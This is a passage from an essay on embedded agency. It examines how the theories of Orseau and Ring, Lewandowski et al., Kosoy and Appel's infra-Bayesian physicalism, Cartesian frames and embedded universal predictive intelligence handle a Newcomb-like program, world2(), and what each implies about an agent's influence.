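Even without a definition of influence, every theory of embedded agents has to assume something about what an agent's decision affects. Nesov's `world2()` is a convenient test of that assumption. An agent that considers its connection with the predictor, `agent2()`, takes one box, and an agent that ignores the connection takes both. Nobody designed the leading theories with `world2()` in mind, so we have to work out from their definitions where each one puts the agent and how many boxes the agent would take.

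### The agent as a length of tape

AIXI computes its actions outside the environment it acts on. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, thought this could cause trouble in the real world, because an agent that doesn't recognise that its memory or hardware could be altered may take large risks. They moved the agent into the environment in two steps. First they put its code and memory where the environment can read and overwrite them, while an outside device with unlimited computing power still computes the agent's next action. Then they removed the device and had the environment compute the agent's actions too. The environment is then like a Turing machine with several tapes, which holds the agent on one tape and uses that tape like any other working memory.

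The theory then needs no separate actions and observations, because the environment reads and writes the agent's tape directly. All that remains is the sequence of the tape's contents, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most *l* bits, that has the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over everything the tape might contain next. The function ρ gives the probability that the environment leaves the tape in that state, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*, chosen so that the total stays finite. You write a program of length at most *l* onto the tape, let the environment run, and add up how well things go. The limit applies only at the start. After that, the environment determines how much memory and computing time the agent gets.

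Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and if *l* is large enough, that program may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge gliders. The theory needs no special rules for death or limited memory, because the environment's ordinary rules produce both.

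The theory also handles some predictors. Suppose a machine in the environment copies the agent's tape at the start, computes from the copy how many boxes the agent will take, and fills the opaque box accordingly. Different initial programs then lead to different predictions, and the best program takes one box.

But `agent2()` doesn't read the tape. It is a constant program in the environment's own rules, so it returns the same output whatever we write as π₁. The agent's tape works like the hole in a context, and `world2()` has only one such hole. Whatever probability ρ gives to each output of `agent2()`, a program that takes both boxes earns 1,000 more in expectation than one that takes a single box. If utility is proportional to money, the best initial program therefore takes both.

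Someone also has to choose π₁. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. A predictor could then study the programmers instead of the program. The definition keeps ρ fixed when comparing values of π₁, so everything the predictor concluded about the programmers also stays fixed. The programmers would be varying their choice while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it, which is the same mistake as varying only the call to `agent()` made by `agent()` itself.

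Orseau and Ring note that an embedded agent affects its environment just by calculating, so an agent that works out the consequences of its actions has to reason about itself. They avoid this problem by computing the value of every possible initial program and selecting the best, whether or not it reasons about itself. This is a reasonable way to define an ideal agent, but whoever makes the selection stands outside the environment and compares complete runs of it, as Alexei does with his video game.

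### A border in the Game of Life

A more recent theory makes more use of the agent's place in the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) is about continual learning, where an agent has to keep adapting because the world is too big for it to learn once and for all. Researchers usually create this situation by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow from the agent being part of the world.

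The environments are universal, meaning they can run any algorithm, and local, meaning each cell's next state depends only on a few nearby cells and the same rule applies everywhere. The Game of Life has both properties. An agent is an automaton that runs in a finite region of such an environment. Some cells hold its internal state, others hold its inputs and outputs, and the environment's rule updates all of them.

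Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the inputs include everything outside the region that can affect the internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory in a partly observed environment, a standard setting in reinforcement learning. They also prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are patterns of input and output that it can't produce. This holds however large the agent is, because the environment is always larger. They define a goal, called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. An agent that pursues an approximate version of this goal does worse if it ever stops learning.

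This is a gain from containment, but it creates a problem for `world2()`. Demski and Garrabrant said that embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels, and the equivalence proof restores them. Suppose that `agent()` runs in one region of the Game of Life and `agent2()` runs in another, a million cells away. A change can spread by at most one cell per step, so nothing in the first region can affect the second in under a million steps. If `agent2()` finishes before then, its output is already part of the hidden state of the environment when `agent()` chooses. An agent that plans in this environment in the usual way will take both boxes, even if the program in the other region is an exact copy of itself.

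### Which computations is the world running?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel start from the outputs of programs instead of a region that holds the agent. They object that AIXI describes the world in terms of what its own camera sees and its own motors do. To connect such a description to physics, a hypothesis needs extra rules that say where the agent is, and these rules make the true hypothesis more complicated than it ought to be. Describing the world this way also makes some strange hypotheses too simple. For example, the hypothesis that everything changes once all the camera's pixels go black is short, so AIXI has to take seriously the possibility that covering its camera would change the laws of physics.

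Their alternative works like this:

1. List the programs that the agent might care about, including its own code. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on the list. Mathematics allows only one such assignment, but the agent hasn't worked out which one, so it considers many.
2. List the possible states of the physical world, in as much detail as you like.
3. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the two lists. It describes which outputs can go with which physical states, and how likely the combinations are.
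4. An operation called the bridge transform works out which facts about the programs' outputs the physical state settles. If it settles what a program outputs, the world is running that program.

"Infra-Bayesian" means that the belief in step 3 is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and that the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. This allows the agent to be uncertain about a program's output without assigning probabilities to the possible outputs.

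A program P that outputs 0 or 1 and a world that consists of one lamp illustrate the fourth step. Under the hypothesis, the lamp is on if P outputs 1 and off if P outputs 0. In one possible case, P outputs 1 and the lamp is on. Changing P's output to 0 without changing the lamp gives a combination that the hypothesis rules out. The lamp's state therefore determines P's output, and the world is running P. If the hypothesis were instead that the lamp is on whatever P outputs, the same change would give an allowed combination, and the world would not need to be running P.

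The answer can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if P outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, which is the smaller probability of "on" (0.2) plus the smaller probability of "off" (0.1). Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the hypothesis allows for P not running, so P is running with probability at least 0.7. The transform never gives an upper limit on the probability that P is running, because a closer look at the lamp could always reveal a small detail that depends on P.

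We asked only whether the lamp would have been compatible with P giving a different output, and we never searched the lamp for P's code. The same question gives the expected answers for Counter, Reader and Parrot. If a hypothesis leaves Counter's output open, and Reader prints whatever Counter prints under that hypothesis, we can infer Counter's output from Reader's printout. If Parrot prints 9 in any case under the hypothesis, we can infer nothing about Counter from Parrot's printout.

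It also gives the right result for `world2()`. The agent's goal can depend on the output of any program on the list. Suppose its goal is to maximize the output of `world2()`, and its hypothesis allows only computational universes in which `agent()` and `agent2()` have equal outputs. To evaluate taking one box, the agent discards every universe in which `agent()` returns 2. In the rest, `agent2()` also returns 1, and `world2()` returns 1,000,000. The same method gives 1,000 for taking two boxes, so the agent takes one.

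If the hypothesis neither fixes the two outputs nor connects them, the worst case is 0 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking two, so the agent takes both.

Kosoy and Appel describe a case even closer to Nesov's question, in which the program that computes how the physical world develops doesn't contain the agent. The agent influences the world only through what they call the "entanglement" of its program with the physics program. The agent's beliefs about mathematics link different policies to different behaviour of the physics program, and so to different histories. Kosoy suggested, in reply to a reader, that the list of physical states might be unnecessary, in which case the theory would be entirely about computations.

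This gives a partial definition of influence without containment. It defines when a program's output affects the world under a given hypothesis, which is more than the other theories of embedded agents offer. But the hypothesis must already include the dependence. The transform turns "the lamp follows P" into "the world is running P", but doesn't establish whether the lamp follows P. Someone given the code of `agent()` and `agent2()` still has to find out that their outputs are equal before writing down the hypothesis.

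The uncertainty is also essential. If a hypothesis includes the fact that Counter prints 9, no physical state is compatible with any other output, so every physical state settles what Counter prints. The world then counts as running Counter even if it contains only Parrot. Kosoy accepts this, and says in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that the universe is always running 2 + 2. If the theory used ordinary probability distributions instead of sets of distributions, more or less every program would always be running. The proof account had the same weakness, since the difference between Reader and Parrot disappeared once the student had found the thousandth prime.

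That seems to make it subjective which programs the world is running, a worry Kosoy and Appel consider. They tentatively answer that an agent which has learned a fact about a computation is itself part of the physical world, so the world now contains that fact. Anyone who knows that this agent is rational would have to agree. Kosoy and Appel list a formal treatment as future work.

A further difficulty arises when programs share a source, as Series and Means do in printing the same digit of π. If a hypothesis includes this equality and the lamp shows what Series prints, the lamp also shows what Means prints. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that when one program's output is a function of another's, you can leave out the first output, apply the transform and fill that output in afterwards without changing the result. This is convenient for an agent that wants to predict the world, but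 it implies that the world runs Means whenever it runs Series, even if nobody has ever written Means.

The most surprising drawback is that such an agent can't act on a preference that some computation not run. It can never rule out that the computation is running, and it judges by the worst case, so it assumes the computation is running whatever it does. Only preferences in favour of running computations can affect its decisions. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable that world is. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself never does harm.

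People have other preferences, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the formalism. One repair is to assume that the world runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows, but then descriptions of the same world at different levels of detail may no longer agree. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew required biting "a strange philosophical bullet". She had found no new problems but had made little progress on the open ones.

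### Dividing the world into agent and environment

If the dependence has to come from somewhere, a theory could simply let us write it down and study what follows. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, do this with a very simple object. A Cartesian frame consists of

- a set A of ways the agent could choose to be;
- a set E of ways the environment could be;
- a function that takes one member of each and returns a possible world.

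A finite frame can be drawn as a matrix with a row for each member of A and a column for each member of E. The same set of possible worlds has many frames, each dividing the world into an agent and everything else in a different way. The agent needs no fixed location, inputs or outputs.

Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem as their example of a decision matrix, with a column for each state of the opaque box:

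| | Box is full | Box is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Here taking both boxes is better in each column. But the theory also allows an environment to be a rule for how the world responds to the agent. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the environment as standing for the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". If the predictor is always right, we can write the problem with one column:

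| | Prediction matches the choice |
| --- | --- |
| Take one box | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | 1,000 |

The theory defines control relative to a frame. An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. It controls a fact if it can do both. In the first matrix, each row has one world where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty, so the agent doesn't control whether the box is full. In the second, the agent does control this, because it can ensure that the box is full by taking one box and prevent it by taking both. The second frame therefore represents the influence of `agent()` through `agent2()` without matching any part of the predictor to the agent.

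Garrabrant also says that an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has the option of following one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. He proves that, as long as the environment has at least one possible state, an agent never controls a fact it can observe. For example, an agent in the second frame can't have the option "take both boxes if the opaque box is full, and otherwise take one". Following this rule would make the box empty if it was full and full if it was empty. The theorem fits what happens when an agent simulates its predictor, since an agent that bases its choice on the contents of the box no longer controls them.

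The theory doesn't determine which of the two matrices is right, so someone has to decide what depends on `agent()` before drawing the matrix. In the theory, a map from one frame to another sends the first agent's options to the second agent's options, and the second environment's states back to the first environment's states, so that the resulting worlds agree. Such a map can relate an agent to one with more options, for example. But no map exists between the two Newcomb matrices in either direction, because each column of the first contains a payoff that never occurs in the second, and no payoff from the second fills a whole row of the first.

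The direction of influence comes from the same decision. We could instead draw a frame in which the predictor, `agent2()`, is the agent, with a row for each prediction and a single column in which `agent()`'s choice always matches the prediction. In that frame, `agent2()` controls how many boxes `agent()` takes. Both frames describe the same possible worlds equally well.

A frame also doesn't explain why a constant program should have more than one row. Garrabrant takes an agent's ability to choose freely from a set of options as the theory's most basic building block and studies what follows from it. That is a sensible way to divide the problem, but when a program's code fixes its output, we also need to explain how the program can have options.

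### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might instead learn the dependence from experience. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, which may include other agents but doesn't include the agent itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent has beliefs about whole universes that include both itself and its environment, so it predicts its own next action as well as its next observation. What it learns about itself can then change what it expects of other agents, and vice versa.

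This matters when agents resemble each other. According to Meulemans and colleagues, agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or animals that share genes, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. In either case, an agent that is about to cooperate has some evidence that the similar agent will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues let their agents act on this evidence, in line with evidential decision theory.

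In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, the agent therefore cooperates. It can also cooperate with an agent that is merely similar. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the agent expects the other player's move to match its own with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Cooperation is better if *q* is above 3/4. Unlike DupocBot, neither player needs to read the other's code.

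Meulemans and colleagues' main result on the behaviour of such agents requires each agent's beliefs to have a "grain of truth", meaning that the true universe is among those it considers. The agents' predictions then become accurate, and their play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with everyone else's.

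A grain of truth is hard to get when agents predict each other. Each agent's list of possible universes has to include one that contains the other agent, whose own list has to include one that contains the first, and so on. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement because it isn't one of the environments it considers. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, which were introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. It may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Agents that use one can consider all computable universes as well as universes that contain agents like themselves, and they can predict each other consistently. Like the halting oracle, the device lets the theory describe ideal agents that nobody could run.

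A third result explains where the belief in similarity comes from. The ideal agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. You can describe two similar agents more briefly together than separately, so a universe that contains them gets more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such beliefs, there is always some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. On their view, an agent that expects similar agents to behave similarly is only applying Occam's razor.

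In `world2()`, an agent like this would take one box if it gave enough weight to universes in which `agent2()` matches it, because taking one box would then be evidence that the opaque box contains the money. It would not need to be told that the outputs match. It could learn this from repeated games, or might expect it from the start because a universe with two similar programs is simpler.

For Nesov's question, however, the theory has the same problems as conditional credences. It treats two agents that independently found the same solution like a predictor and the agent it studies, so it doesn't distinguish influence from a shared source. An agent that acts on this kind of evidence would also pay the honest researcher whose message arrives only when paying goes together with good news, although the payment changes nothing. Having some mutual information isn't necessarily enough either,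 since the players in the prisoner's dilemma need *q* to be above 3/4.

In the equilibrium result, an agent's predictions become accurate about what actually happens, but the agent learns little about actions it never takes and can still be wrong about them. For example, an agent that always defects against its twin, and believes the twin would defect even if it cooperated, never tests that belief. Its play can count as a subjective equilibrium even though both agents would do better by cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter kind, the embedded equilibrium, which uses the true similarities between the agents, but the convergence result is about subjective equilibria.

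### Where containment is enough

Research on damage to agents doesn't need an answer to Nesov's question. When an anvil falls on an agent, a glider hits its heart, or something overwrites its memory, the effect starts where the agent is and spreads from there. Limits on memory and computing time also depend only on the agent's region and what the environment supplies. For such problems, Orseau and Ring's tape and the finite regions of Lewandowski and colleagues provide definitions that people can already use to prove theorems.

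Containment can also account for some cases of prediction. If a predictor scans the agent, the agent's code physically causes the prediction, so a designer who compares programs before the scan will find that the prediction varies with the program. Containment fails when the agent decides after the scan, because its action can no longer affect the prediction. It also fails when the predictor has never had contact with the agent and relies on a theorem about all agents of that kind.

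The same division applies to cooperation between similar agents. A company that installs one program on a thousand machines can treat the machines as a context with a thousand holes and choose the program that does best when it fills all of them. But when the program itself has to act, it must identify which other programs will act as it does, and searching for its own code won't find them if they are later versions or come from another company. If two agents have a common origin, someone could vary the process that made them both, but neither agent can do that through its own choice. If they reached the same solution independently, there is no common process to vary.

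A formal theory of these cases has to take the dependence as a premise, in the form of a joint hypothesis, a matrix or a belief about which universes are likely. Its theorems about who cooperates, or how many boxes an agent takes, are only as reliable as that premise, and two theories can disagree about `world2()` without a mathematical error in either. The premise can overstate or understate the dependence. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cooperates because it overestimates its connection with an unrelated player gets one point less than it would by defecting, whatever the other player does. An agent that defects because it misses its connection with a twin gets one point less than it would by cooperating.
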